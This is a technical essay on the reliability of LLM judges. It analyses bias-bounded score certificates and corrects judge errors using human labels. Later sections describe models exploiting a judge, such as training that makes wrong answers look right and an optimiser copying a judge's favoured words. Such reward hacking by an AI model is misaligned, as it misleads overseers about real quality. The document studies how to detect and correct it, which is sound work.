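The proof divides the permitted distance τ into two parts, a for the bias and τ − a for the noise. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so ‖Δ + B‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ + ‖B‖. The total can therefore exceed τ only if the bias exceeds its part or the noise exceeds its part. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. This gives

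Pr[ ‖Δ + B‖ > τ ] ≤ Pr[ ‖Δ‖ > a ] + Pr[ ‖B‖ > τ − a ].

Markov's inequality limits the probability for the bias. If a quantity is never negative, it can't often be far above its average, because frequent large values would raise the average. With an average of 1, for example, it can reach 200 at most 0.5% of the time. Here the quantity is ‖Δ‖², and its average is S², so

Pr[ ‖Δ‖ > a ] ≤ S²/a².

Choosing a = S√(2/δ) makes the right-hand side equal to δ/2. The algorithm's precondition follows from this choice, because a must be smaller than τ.

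For the noise, each entry of B is the difference between two independent normal draws, so it has variance 2σ². Dividing ‖B‖² by 2σ² therefore gives a sum of d squared standard normal variables. Such a sum X has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and its average is d. Laurent and Massart proved in 2000 that X rarely rises far above this average. *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* (2022) gives their result in the form needed here. For any positive t,

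Pr[ X ≥ d + 2√(dt) + 2t ] ≤ e^(−t).

With t = log(2/δ), the right-hand side is again δ/2. The noise therefore exceeds a length of

σ√( 2( d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ) ) )

with probability at most δ/2. The developer needs this length to be no more than τ − a, and solving for σ gives σ_max. The two halves add up to δ, which completes the proof.

The chi-squared bound is fairly tight. With 500 scores and δ/2 = 0.005, it puts the limit for X at about 614, while the exact value is about 585, so the permitted noise is only about 2% lower than it could be. Markov's inequality can be much looser. If every neighbour moved the scores by the same distance, the part reserved for the bias would only have to equal S. The proof reserves S√(2/δ), which is about 14 times as much when δ = 0.01, because it assumes nothing about how the shifts are distributed. A judge's scores might stay the same under 99.5%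 of the perturbations and shift a lot under the rest, and those shifts would then be about 14 times the RMS value.

The formula sets a maximum for the noise, whereas differential privacy requires a minimum because more noise gives more protection. Here the noise uses up part of the permitted distance, and Markov's inequality would give a bound even without added noise. Feuer and colleagues want the noise to make patterns of bias hard to distinguish from random variation, but the limit on distance doesn't depend on this effect.

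### Shrinking scores towards a fixed centre

If a judge is too sensitive to meet the precondition, the developer can move all its scores closer to a fixed value μ before adding noise. Each score x becomes

g(x) = αx + (1 − α)μ,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.05 and μ = 5, scores of 3 and 8 become 4.90 and 5.15. They stay in the same order, but the gap between them falls from 5 points to 0.25.

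The gap between an original score and its perturbed version falls by the same factor. Both versions have the same μ, which cancels out:

g(f(D)) − g(f(D′)) = α( f(D) − f(D′) ).

Every distance is now α times its old value, so the RMS distance is too, and the sensitivity falls from S to αS. The precondition becomes τ > αS√(2/δ). A small enough α will satisfy it for any judge, but it also shrinks the differences between the scores of good and bad answers. Other transformations also work. If one multiplies the distance between any two lists of scores by at most L, the new sensitivity is at most LS.

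The centre has to stay the same when the batch changes, so it can't be the batch's own average, which can move when T perturbs the answers. With 500 answers scored between 0 and 1, perturbing one answer can move the average by up to 1/500. The formula adds the centre to all 500 scores, so this movement can add up to a distance of almost √500/500, or about 0.045.

At δ = 0.01, this extra term matters for a batch of 500, although Feuer and colleagues describe it as small for large batches. With τ = 0.5, the total sensitivity has to stay below 0.035, and the term alone can exceed that when α is small. Under their bound, the term drops below 0.035 only for batches of more than about 800 answers. It is simpler to avoid the problem by choosing the centre in advance, calculating it from a separate set of answers, or using an average from earlier batches that is kept fixed during certification.

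### A worked calibration

With τ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and d = 500, the factor √(2/δ) is about 14.1. Without shrinkage, the sensitivity must therefore be below 0.5/14.1, or about 0.035.

If the measured sensitivity is 0.5, then α has to be below 0.035/0.5, or about 0.071. Suppose the developer chooses α = 0.05. The sensitivity falls to 0.025, the part of τ reserved for the bias is 0.025 × 14.1, or about 0.354, and about 0.146 is left for the noise. Since log(2/δ) is about 5.30, the denominator of the formula is

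√( 2(500 + 102.9 + 10.6) ) ≈ 35.0,

and σ_max is 0.146/35.0, or about 0.0042.

This much noise distorts the scores little, because a difference of one point on the original scale is now 0.05, about 12 times the standard deviation of the noise. But only an unusually stable judge has a sensitivity of 0.5, which corresponds to an RMS shift of 0.022 points per score. The table repeats the calculation for larger shifts. In each row, α reduces the sensitivity to 0.025, so σ_max is 0.0042.

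| RMS shift per score | Sensitivity of the batch | α must be below | α chosen | One-point difference divided by the noise's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.05 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 0.0032 | 0.0022 | 0.5 |

If perturbations typically move each score by half a point, the maximum noise is about twice a real one-point difference. A developer who needs to compare individual answers would have to use less noise than the formula allows. The average of all 500 scores would still be usable, because averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about 22.

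The even split of δ is convenient but not the best choice here. The theorem also allows the developer to assign 0.009 to the bias and 0.001 to the noise, which raises the highest permitted sensitivity from 0.035 to 0.047 and, in the example with α = 0.05, the permitted noise from 0.0042 to 0.0067. Increasing the bias's share helps a lot because Markov's inequality gives a loose bound on rare events, and reducing the noise's share does little harm because the noise limit depends on δ only through a logarithm.

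An average-case bound is worth having only if S is small. For 500 scores on a scale from 1 to 10, shrinkage alone guarantees that no change to the batch can move the scores by more than α × 201. The average-case method has to allow for α × 14.1 × S, which is smaller only if S is below about 14.2, or 0.64 points per score. If S is larger, the worst-case bound needs less shrinkage and covers every possible change. Some judges exceed this threshold. In Xu and colleagues' tests, unfavourable changes lowered Qwen3-14B's scores by 0.94 points on average, and the RMS shift must be at least that large because an RMS is never smaller than the average.

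### Extending the bound to biases nobody has measured

The proof uses the neighbour generator only to obtain the number S, so it does not matter whether the generator changes layout, tone or something nobody has thought of. If the developer calibrates α and σ for a sensitivity of 0.5, the same bound holds for every generator whose sensitivity on that batch is 0.5 or less.

Feuer and colleagues turn this into a way of covering unknown biases. The developer measures the sensitivity to several known biases, with generators T₁ to Tₖ, and calibrates to the largest result:

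S_max = max( S₁, …, Sₖ ).

Calibrating to the largest sensitivity among the known biases is called conservative calibration. Suppose the sensitivities are 0.3 for layout, 0.2 for tone and 0.5 for fake citations. Calibrating to 0.5 would also cover an undiscovered bias, such as a preference for a certain opening word, if its sensitivity was no higher than 0.5. A bias discovered by an adversary is covered on the same condition, but the bound doesn't cover the case where someone tries many variants and submits the best.

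The calibration also covers random mixtures of the measured biases. If a generator uses Tᵢ with probability wᵢ, its squared sensitivity is the weighted average ΣwᵢSᵢ², which can't exceed the largest Sᵢ². An equal mixture of the three biases above has a sensitivity of about 0.36. But each neighbour in the mixture has only one of the biases. If an answer has both a new layout and a fake citation, and the two biases move the scores in the same direction without interacting, the sensitivity is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is above the calibrated level. A developer who expects biases to occur together should therefore measure their combined effect.

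The guarantee weakens gradually if an unknown bias is larger than the calibration allows. In the worked example, the bias and the noise each have a failure probability of at most 0.5%. By Markov's inequality, the bound on the bias's failure probability grows with the square of the bias's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 0.8 instead of 0.5, this bound rises to about 1.3%, and the total bound rises from 1% to 1.8%. If the bias is five times as large as assumed, the total is 13%. At about 14 times, the total reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

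A developer can't check directly which of these cases applies, because the judge's sensitivity to an undiscovered bias can't be measured. Feuer and colleagues therefore say that the guarantee covers unknown biases only if the judge's RMS sensitivity to them is no larger than its RMS sensitivity to the biases already measured.

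## What the bias-bounded certificate does and does not guarantee

The theorem behind average bias-boundedness holds whenever its assumptions do, but a developer also needs to know whether the modified scores are still useful and which biases the calibration covers. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar report that for four judges the modified scores mostly stay close to the originals. However, a method can keep scores close to the originals and still leave a bias unchanged.

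### The experiments

The tests used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots on the Chatbot Arena website. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar looked at two kinds of bias. Formatting bias is a judge's reaction to an answer's layout. Schematic bias is the part of a judge's overall verdict that its own scores on the rubric's criteria can't explain. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this second measure on the same benchmark.

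With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the modified scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, and most combinations of judge and bias stayed above 80%. Formatting bias was consistently the easier of the two to handle, and the dataset sometimes made a large difference too. All four judges date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are weak evidence of how much correlation a current judge would keep. The code is public, so anyone with access to a newer judge could repeat the test.

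One passage of the paper gives τ as 0.05 instead of 0.5. Readers can't tell from the reported correlations which value is right. If a developer divides both τ and α by ten, the formula for σ_max gives a tenth as much noise. The noise and the gaps between scores shrink by the same factor, so the correlation with the original scores doesn't change. The developer could certify τ = 0.0005 this way without losing any more correlation. A value of τ therefore means little unless the developer also reports α.

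### What the noise contributes

Because the method sets no minimum for the noise, a developer may add almost none. The experiments don't test this case, but the formulas show what happens as the noise approaches zero. Markov's inequality alone then gives

Pr[ shift > τ ] ≤ (αS/τ)².

In the earlier worked example, with S = 0.5, α = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25%, whereas the certificate with noise guaranteed only 1%. A developer who accepts 1% could drop the noise and raise α to 0.1, which would double the gaps between the published scores.

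At its maximum, the noise also moves the scores more than the bias does. The average squared distance between two published lists is

(αS)² + 2dσ².

In the same example, the bias contributes an RMS distance of 0.025 and the noise contributes about 0.13, so the limit on shifts comes from shrinkage alone.

The noise can hide patterns of bias, as Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar intend, only if there is enough of it. Differential privacy ensures this by setting a minimum. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets, the probability of any set of outcomes under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact condition for normally distributed noise:

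Φ(G/2σ − εσ/G) − e^ε Φ(−G/2σ − εσ/G) ≤ δ.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and G is the largest distance that any neighbour can cause. The left-hand side falls as σ rises, so the condition sets a minimum for the noise.

With G = 0.025, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, that minimum is about 0.079. In the worked example, the bias-bounded method allows at most 0.0042, about a nineteenth of the minimum. The true gap would be wider, because G has to cover the largest shift and 0.025 is the RMS shift.

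The noise is too small to hide the bias. Suppose an observer knows the shrunken scores for the original answers and for a perturbed version, and the two sets of scores are 0.025 apart. If the observer then sees one noisy list, the best statistical test identifies which version produced the list about 99.9% of the time.

Differential privacy still holds after any later processing of the published result, so Balle and Wang can remove some of the noise afterwards without weakening the privacy guarantee. A limit on distance may not hold after such processing, because anyone who knows α and μ can reverse the shrinkage by subtracting (1 − α)μ from each score and dividing by α. With α = 0.05, this turns a tolerance of 0.5 into a tolerance of 10, or about 0.45 points per score if all 500 scores move equally. A leaderboard that standardises scores to a common spread would also undo the shrinkage,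 even if nobody intended it.

On the original scale, the noise-free certificate adds no information about the judge. With α = 0.1, it limits the shift in the published scores to 0.5 with 99% probability. This is equivalent to the raw scores shifting by at most 5 with the same probability, which the developer could have reported after measuring S, without modifying any scores.

### A lead that comes from bias

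Suppose two answers both deserve 7.0, but the judge gives one of them 7.3 because it has bullet points. Shrinking the scores toward a centre of 5 with α = 0.05 changes them to 5.10 and 5.115. The gap caused by bias falls from 0.3 to 0.015, but the answer with bullet points still scores higher. Shrinkage multiplies every gap by the same positive number, so it can't change the order of any two answers.

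Noise can change the order, but it is as likely to reverse a real lead as an unearned one of the same size. With the maximum noise of 0.0042 on each score, the answer with bullet points stays ahead 99.4% of the time. For a judge with an RMS shift of 0.1 points per score, which needs more shrinkage, the same answer would stay ahead only about 70% of the time. An answer that really was 0.3 points better would lose its lead just as often.

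On a leaderboard, the bias is even more likely to decide the order. If one model writes bullet points in all 500 answers and the bias adds 0.3 points to each, its average rises by 0.3. Averaging cuts the noise by a factor of about 22, so the noise almost never reverses this lead.

A large shift in the scores can also leave a ranking intact. Feuer and colleagues (2025) had judges score an answer's criteria either all at once or one at a time. The raw scores changed dramatically, but the order of the models stayed the same. A certificate that covered this change of prompt would need heavy shrinkage to control a shift that didn't affect the ranking. Someone who publishes a ranking would learn more by counting how often perturbations swap two models.

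### What the retained correlation can show

Shrinking all scores in the same way leaves their correlation with the originals at exactly 100%. Under the published formulas, any loss must therefore come from the noise or from a step that treats scores differently. If it all comes from the noise and the figures are ordinary correlations between individual scores, a correlation of 61% means the noise was about 1.3 times as large as the spread of the shrunken scores. A correlation of 99% means it was about a seventh as large. In that case, the developer could have kept the correlation at almost 100% every time by adding less noise, and the certificate would still have been valid.

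The original scores are also a poor standard for checking whether a bias is gone, because they contain it. Removing a large bias would lower the correlation with them, while changing nothing would keep it at 100%. To show that the modified scores are better, a developer would have to compare them with something that doesn't share the bias, such as correct labels.

A stable score isn't necessarily a good one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges, found that a judge can have a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and still be severely biased towards one position. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer repeats its verdicts perfectly. If the neighbour generator changes only the layout, not the order of the answers, that judge's measured sensitivity is zero, so its scores need no shrinkage.

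In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose measuring both how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter and how often it changes after an edit that should. They prove that neither rate limits the other. For example, a judge that always gives the same verdict scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or layout, while others changed the correct verdict, for instance by turning "in this basin" into "in all basins", or "may improve" into "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators decided which edits made a claim stronger or broader, so that no language model had to supply the correct answer.

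The researchers collected a graded score from each judge and chose the cut-off between verdicts so they could compare judges at a similar level of stability. At that level, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. All seven judges detected a broader claim more often than a more confident one, by about 12 percentage points on average.

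Because these edits were small, the judges may well catch larger errors more often. A cut-off that made the judges less stable might also have made them more sensitive. But someone who tested only for stability would have found little wrong with the judges.

Shrinking the scores moves a judge towards one that gives every answer the same verdict. Suppose an answer needs a score of at least 7 to pass, on a scale from 1 to 10. With a centre of 5 and α = 0.05, all published scores lie between 4.80 and 5.25, so every answer fails and the verdicts are perfectly stable but useless. If the developer also shrinks the pass mark, from 7 to 5.10, then without noise every answer gets the same verdict as before, including those that passed because of a bias.

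A better measure of a judge's quality is how strongly it reacts to real flaws compared with harmless changes. If a factual error lowers an answer's score by 1 point and a new layout moves it by 0.3, the ratio is about 3.3. Shrinkage reduces these shifts to 0.05 and 0.015 but leaves the ratio unchanged. To improve the ratio, the developer has to change the judge, the prompt or the way several judgments are combined.

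### How the experiments combine sensitivities

The claim to cover unknown biases depends on calibrating to the largest measured sensitivity. In the experiments, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar instead combine the sensitivities by root mean square, which gives a lower value than the largest sensitivity unless all of them are equal. They note that more conservative ways of combining the sensitivities always make debiasing harder.

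In the earlier example, fake citations had the largest sensitivity, 0.5, and the root mean square of the three sensitivities is about 0.36. The guarantee would cover an undiscovered bias with a sensitivity of 0.4 if the developer had calibrated to 0.5, but not if they had calibrated to 0.36. Calibrating to 0.36 would leave out even the measured bias towards fake citations.

The guarantee for the measured biases weakens only by a limited amount. If the developer splits δ = 1% evenly and calibrates to 0.36, the bound on the failure probability for fake citations rises from 1% to about 1.5%. With k measured biases, the largest sensitivity is at most √k times the root mean square, so the half of δ assigned to the bias grows at most k-fold. The total is therefore at most 1.5% for two biases and 2% for three. No such limit applies to an unknown bias, because its sensitivity could be anything.

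### A schematic score is not a shift

The schematic measure raises a more basic problem. In their 2025 study, Feuer and colleagues had each judge compare an answer with one from a base model. The judge gave scores from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and a sixth score for its overall verdict. The researchers then predicted the overall verdict from the five criteria using two regressions, a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products, and kept the better fit. The R² of that fit is the share of the variation in verdicts that the criteria explain.

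The bias-bounded method turns this into a sensitivity with the formula

S_sch = √(1 − R²).

The table applies this formula to the 2025 results.

| Judge | Variation the criteria don't explain | Schematic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 0.67 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% | 0.72 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.77–0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% | 0.84 |
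| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 0.93–0.95 |

The R² results are worrying for anyone who relies on the rubric, but they don't provide the distance the theorem requires. That distance is between a judge's scores before and after a perturbation, and calculating R² involves no perturbation.

A large bias can have a schematic sensitivity of zero. Suppose a judge adds 0.6 points to every criterion score when an answer has bullet points, and its overall verdict is the average of those scores. The verdict also rises by 0.6, so the scores still explain it perfectly (R² = 1). The 2025 study found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. This could be because a single impression of an answer moved all of its scores, or because good answers tend to be good in every respect.

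The measure can also be high without any bias. If a judge's overall verdict varies at random from run to run, the criteria explain less of it, even though no feature of the answers shifts the verdict systematically.

The units don't match either. S_sch is never more than 1, however many answers the judge scores, but the distance between two lists of scores grows with their length. Suppose GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts have a standard deviation of one point. The unexplained part is then about 0.51 points per verdict, but across 500 verdicts its length is 0.51 × √500, or about 11.4. Even if all of it were bias, a developer who put 0.51 into the noise formula would understate the sensitivity by a factor of 22.

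The experiments' formula for combining sensitivities also contains a psychometric term, which appears to come from the 2025 study as well. That study calculates it from how consistent the scores for each criterion are and how well the criteria can be told apart, and multiplies the result by the width of the scoring scale. This term isn't a distance between neighbouring scores either. The schematic measure has no such multiplier, so a root mean square of the two mixes different units.

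The certificates for schematic bias therefore don't follow from the theorem, even if the calculations are correct. Formatting bias doesn't have this problem, because a developer can alter the layout of an answer and see how the score changes.

### One answer or the whole batch

For formatting, the outcome depends on how many answers differ between a neighbouring batch and the original. The proof allows any number, but the paper's discussion of the shrinkage centre assumes only one. Sensitivity to a one-answer change can be far too low for a bias that affects many answers at once.

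Suppose bullet points raise every score by 0.6. A neighbour that adds them to one answer moves the list of scores by a distance of 0.6. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the developer may then choose α = 0.05. If all 500 answers get bullet points, the raw scores move by 0.6 × √500, or about 13.4, and the shrunken scores by 0.67. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.5 every time, although the certified rate is at most 1%. To cover the whole batch, α would have to be below about 0.0026.

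This case is common on leaderboards, because a model that uses bullet points tends to use them in most of its answers. The theorem still holds, but it covers only neighbours like those the generator produces. A generator that rewrites all 500 answers in the same style would measure the right sensitivity, but the developer would have to shrink the scores about 22 times as much.

### Limits that its developers acknowledge

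Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar acknowledge several limits besides the condition on unknown biases. They don't claim that a certified judge is accurate, that its scores are comparable with another judge's, or that it considers every part of its input. They also note that a judge's preferences are themselves a systematic pattern, so the method keeps more of the useful signal when the judge is already stable.

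The warning about finite samples matters most when large shifts are rare. Suppose 5% of neighbours move the scores far beyond the tolerance and the rest hardly move them. A sample of 20 neighbours contains none of the harmful ones about 36% of the time. In those cases, the developer would measure a low sensitivity and issue a certificate with a stated failure probability of 1%, when the real one is about 5%.

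Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar leave a formal treatment of this problem to future work. The safety margin they recommend requires an upper limit on the size of a shift, because no sample can rule out a rare and enormous one. The scoring scale provides a limit, but it is very high, about 201 for 500 scores from 1 to 10.

A developer with a large budget could instead count how many neighbours exceed the tolerance. If none of 299 independent neighbours does, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such neighbours would. This method requires neither Markov's inequality nor an estimate of S, and the scores need less shrinkage if the largest shifts are close to the typical one. But for a benchmark with 500 questions, the judge would have to grade almost 150,000 perturbed answers, and the result would apply only to neighbours from the same generator.

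### Where the method is useful

The strongest argument for average bias-boundedness is that it requires developers to measure how far scores move and report the result as a number, which many people who use LLM judges never do. The measurement needs no human labels or access to the judge's internals, so even a customer of a commercial judge can make it. The method works for scores as well as for choices between two answers, and it covers every answer in the batch, whereas Trust or Escalate, the closest earlier method, gives no judgment when its confidence is low.

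The sensitivity is useful even to someone who never publishes a shrunken score. Suppose two judges react equally strongly to factual errors, but random layout changes move one judge's scores by 0.02 points and the other's by 0.5. The first judge is the better choice if layout has nothing to do with merit. Readers can make this comparison only if the developer publishes S, α, the number of neighbours and a description of the generator, as well as τ and δ.

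Shrinkage alone can help when the judge's score is only part of a total. Suppose a program gives a coding answer 1 point for passing all its tests, and the developer adds an LLM judge's score for readability. With α = 0.05, the judge's scale from 1 to 10 shrinks to a range of 0.45 points, so no bias in the judge, even one found by deliberate search, can lift a failing answer above a passing one. This worst-case guarantee needs neither noise nor a neighbour generator.

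If the judge supplies the entire reward, shrinkage limits exploitation only by slowing all learning. In the training formula given earlier, the reward appears as R/β, where β controls how close the model stays to its starting point, so multiplying R by 0.05 has the same effect as multiplying β by 20. This weakens the incentive to write better answers as well as the incentive to exploit the judge's biases. Some training methods divide the rewards by their spread, which cancels the shrinkage completely.

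## Correcting a judge with a random sample of human labels

Average bias-boundedness can't show whether a judge's scores were right to begin with. A developer who can pay for some human labels can check this. Suppose a judge has graded 10,200 answers and experts grade a random 200 of them. The average gap between the experts' grades and the judge's on those 200 estimates the judge's average error on all 10,200. The gap includes the effects of length, layout, triple spaces and everything else that sways the judge, so the developer can remove a bias's effect on the average without identifying the bias.

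### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, or PPI. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) reports that researchers proposed an essentially equivalent method in 2018 to correct older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE. It improved the efficiency of human labelling by only about 10%.

Suppose each answer is either right or wrong. Let z be the correct grade (1 or 0), ẑ the judge's grade and θ the true share of right answers. With N unlabelled answers and n labelled ones, the estimate of θ is

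θ̂ = (1/N) Σ ẑᵢ + (1/n) Σ (zⱼ − ẑⱼ).

The first sum runs over the unlabelled answers and the second over the labelled ones. If the judge passes 62% of the unlabelled answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones is 2 percentage points higher than the experts', the estimate is 60%.

The first part has expected value E[ẑ] and the second has E[z] − E[ẑ], so their sum has expected value E[z], which is θ. This holds for samples of any size, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) confirms. Even with a judge that answered at random, the estimate would be unbiased, though very imprecise.

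The precision depends on the variance,

Var(ẑ)/N + Var(z − ẑ)/n.

The developer can reduce the first term at little cost by running the judge on more answers. Reducing the second term requires more human labels or a judge whose errors vary less from answer to answer. If the judge overrated every answer by exactly 0.6 points, the second term would be zero, and a single label would be enough to measure the bias.

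For example, suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and fails 80% of wrong ones, and a model answers 60% of questions correctly. The judge then wrongly passes 8% of all answers and wrongly fails 6%. With 200 human labels and 10,000 unlabelled answers, the standard error of the PPI estimate is about 2.7 percentage points. With the 200 labels alone, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and reaching PPI's precision without the judge would take about 330 labels.

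With a poor judge, the correction can add more noise than the judge's grades remove. A refinement called PPI++ therefore takes a weighted average, with weight λ on the PPI estimate and 1 − λ on the average of the labels alone. The best weight is

λ = Cov(z, ẑ) / ((1 + n/N) Var(ẑ)).

If the judge's grades are unrelated to the correct ones, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the labels. With the best weight, the variance is never higher than that of the labels alone. In the example, λ is about 0.70, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 390 labels alone, though it uses only 200. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) extends PPI to use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible rating, which contain more information than a single grade.

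### Correcting for two kinds of error

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen developed in 1978 for medical tests. It treats wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers separately. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate p is then

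p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

and solving for the true accuracy gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8, an observed pass rate of 0.62 becomes 0.42/0.70, or 0.60.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Without a correction, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by J. For a judge with J = 0.7, models with true accuracies of 50% and 90% have pass rates of 55% and 83%. The uncorrected rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. For this judge, it is correct only for a model with an accuracy of 67%.

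The formula has an advantage when the labelled answers come from one model and the developer wants to evaluate another. Suppose the new model is right 80% of the time and the judge's two error rates are the same for both models. The judge passes 76% of the new model's answers, and the formula correctly turns this into 80%. A PPI correction based on the old model's answers would subtract 2 points and give 74%, so PPI needs labels for the new model's own answers. Of the five estimators that Lee and colleagues compare, only theirs remains unbiased when the share of right answers changes in this way.

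This flexibility makes the estimate less precise, because the formula divides the variance by J². With 100 labelled right answers, 100 labelled wrong ones and 10,000 judged answers, the standard error in the example is 3.5 points, no better than with 200 labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labelling. With many labels, unlimited judged answers and q₀ = q₁ = q, it requires

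(θ − ½)² ≤ ½ − 1/(4(2q − 1)²).

This condition can hold only if q is at least about 85%. At q = 90%, it holds when the accuracy θ is between 17% and 83%.

None of the seven judges tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena reached the region where the correction wins, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers. On Chatbot Arena, 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. A developer who can label each model's own answers will usually do better with PPI++.

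### What happens when a model exploits the judge

Now suppose training teaches the model to make its wrong answers look right. Its true accuracy stays at 60%, but the judge fails only 60% of the wrong answers instead of 80%. The pass rate rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. A developer who applies the old error rates estimates the accuracy as (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or about 0.71.

The old correction made the estimate slightly worse than the uncorrected pass rate. The exploit added 8 points to the pass rate, and dividing by J = 0.7 increased this error to 11 points.

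| Case | True accuracy | Judge's pass rate | PPI, old labels | Sensitivity and specificity formula, old labels | PPI, new labels (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 62% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Better model, same error rates | 80% | 76% | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| Model that exploits the judge | 60% | 70% | 68% | 71% | 60% |

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates stay fixed, because developers normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. But the rates can change even if the judge grades each answer as it did before. Suppose it rejects 95% of obviously wrong answers and 35% of persuasive wrong ones. If a quarter of a model's wrong answers are persuasive, q₀ is 80%. If training raises that share to 58%, q₀ falls to about 60%.

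*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this problem "transport failure". Even if the questions are identical, a new model can answer them in a style that interacts with the judge's bias, so the old link between scores and quality no longer holds. The paper proposes labeling some of the new model's answers and testing whether the old calibration still predicts their average quality. If it doesn't, the developer has to recalibrate or drop the claim about the new model's average quality.

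That test can need many labels. In the example, 87% of the original model's answers that the judge passed were right, as were 16% of those it failed. Applying these rates to the exploiting model predicts an accuracy of about 66%, when its true accuracy is 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a conventional 5% test, the developer would need about 420 labels. Those labels alone would estimate the exploiting model's accuracy with a standard error of 2.4 points, so it makes sense to use them for a new estimate whatever the test's result.

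Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of old labelled answers would not reveal the exploit, because the old answers don't contain it. It can still help detect when a provider has changed the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) covers how to tell whether the evaluated system or the judge has changed.

Lee and colleagues suggest relaxing their assumption by estimating the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers, correcting each group, and then averaging the results. This handles a model that starts writing longer answers. But someone must first suspect that length affects the judge's errors, so the method loses its main advantage over an audit of named biases.

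Selecting answers by their scores causes the same problem without any training. In the earlier model of best-of-n selection, the judge's average error was only 0.02 points on ordinary answers but about 1.7 points on answers that scored highest out of 100. A correction based on ordinary answers would remove almost none of the 1.7-point error. Human labels on a random sample of the selected answers would measure it correctly.

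In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimiser learned to copy the judge's favoured words, and the measured result rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Nothing on the scoreboard distinguished this rise from real progress, but human labels on the new outputs could have.

### Comparing two models

A correction can also fail when nobody has tried to exploit the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using two larger models as judges. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimates of this lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

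| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared between models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

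When the correction used the same judge error rates for both models, it favored the wrong model with high confidence and made the mistake roughly two to three times as large. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any mismatch between the error rates for the two models.

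Only PPI++ got the direction right, and even its estimates were about 9 or 10 points too high. PPI is unbiased over many random samples, so the error may come from an unlucky sample. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate, and PPI++ worked well. Using shared error rates again wrongly put Qwen 2.5 ahead, although the judges' J values for the two models didn't differ significantly.

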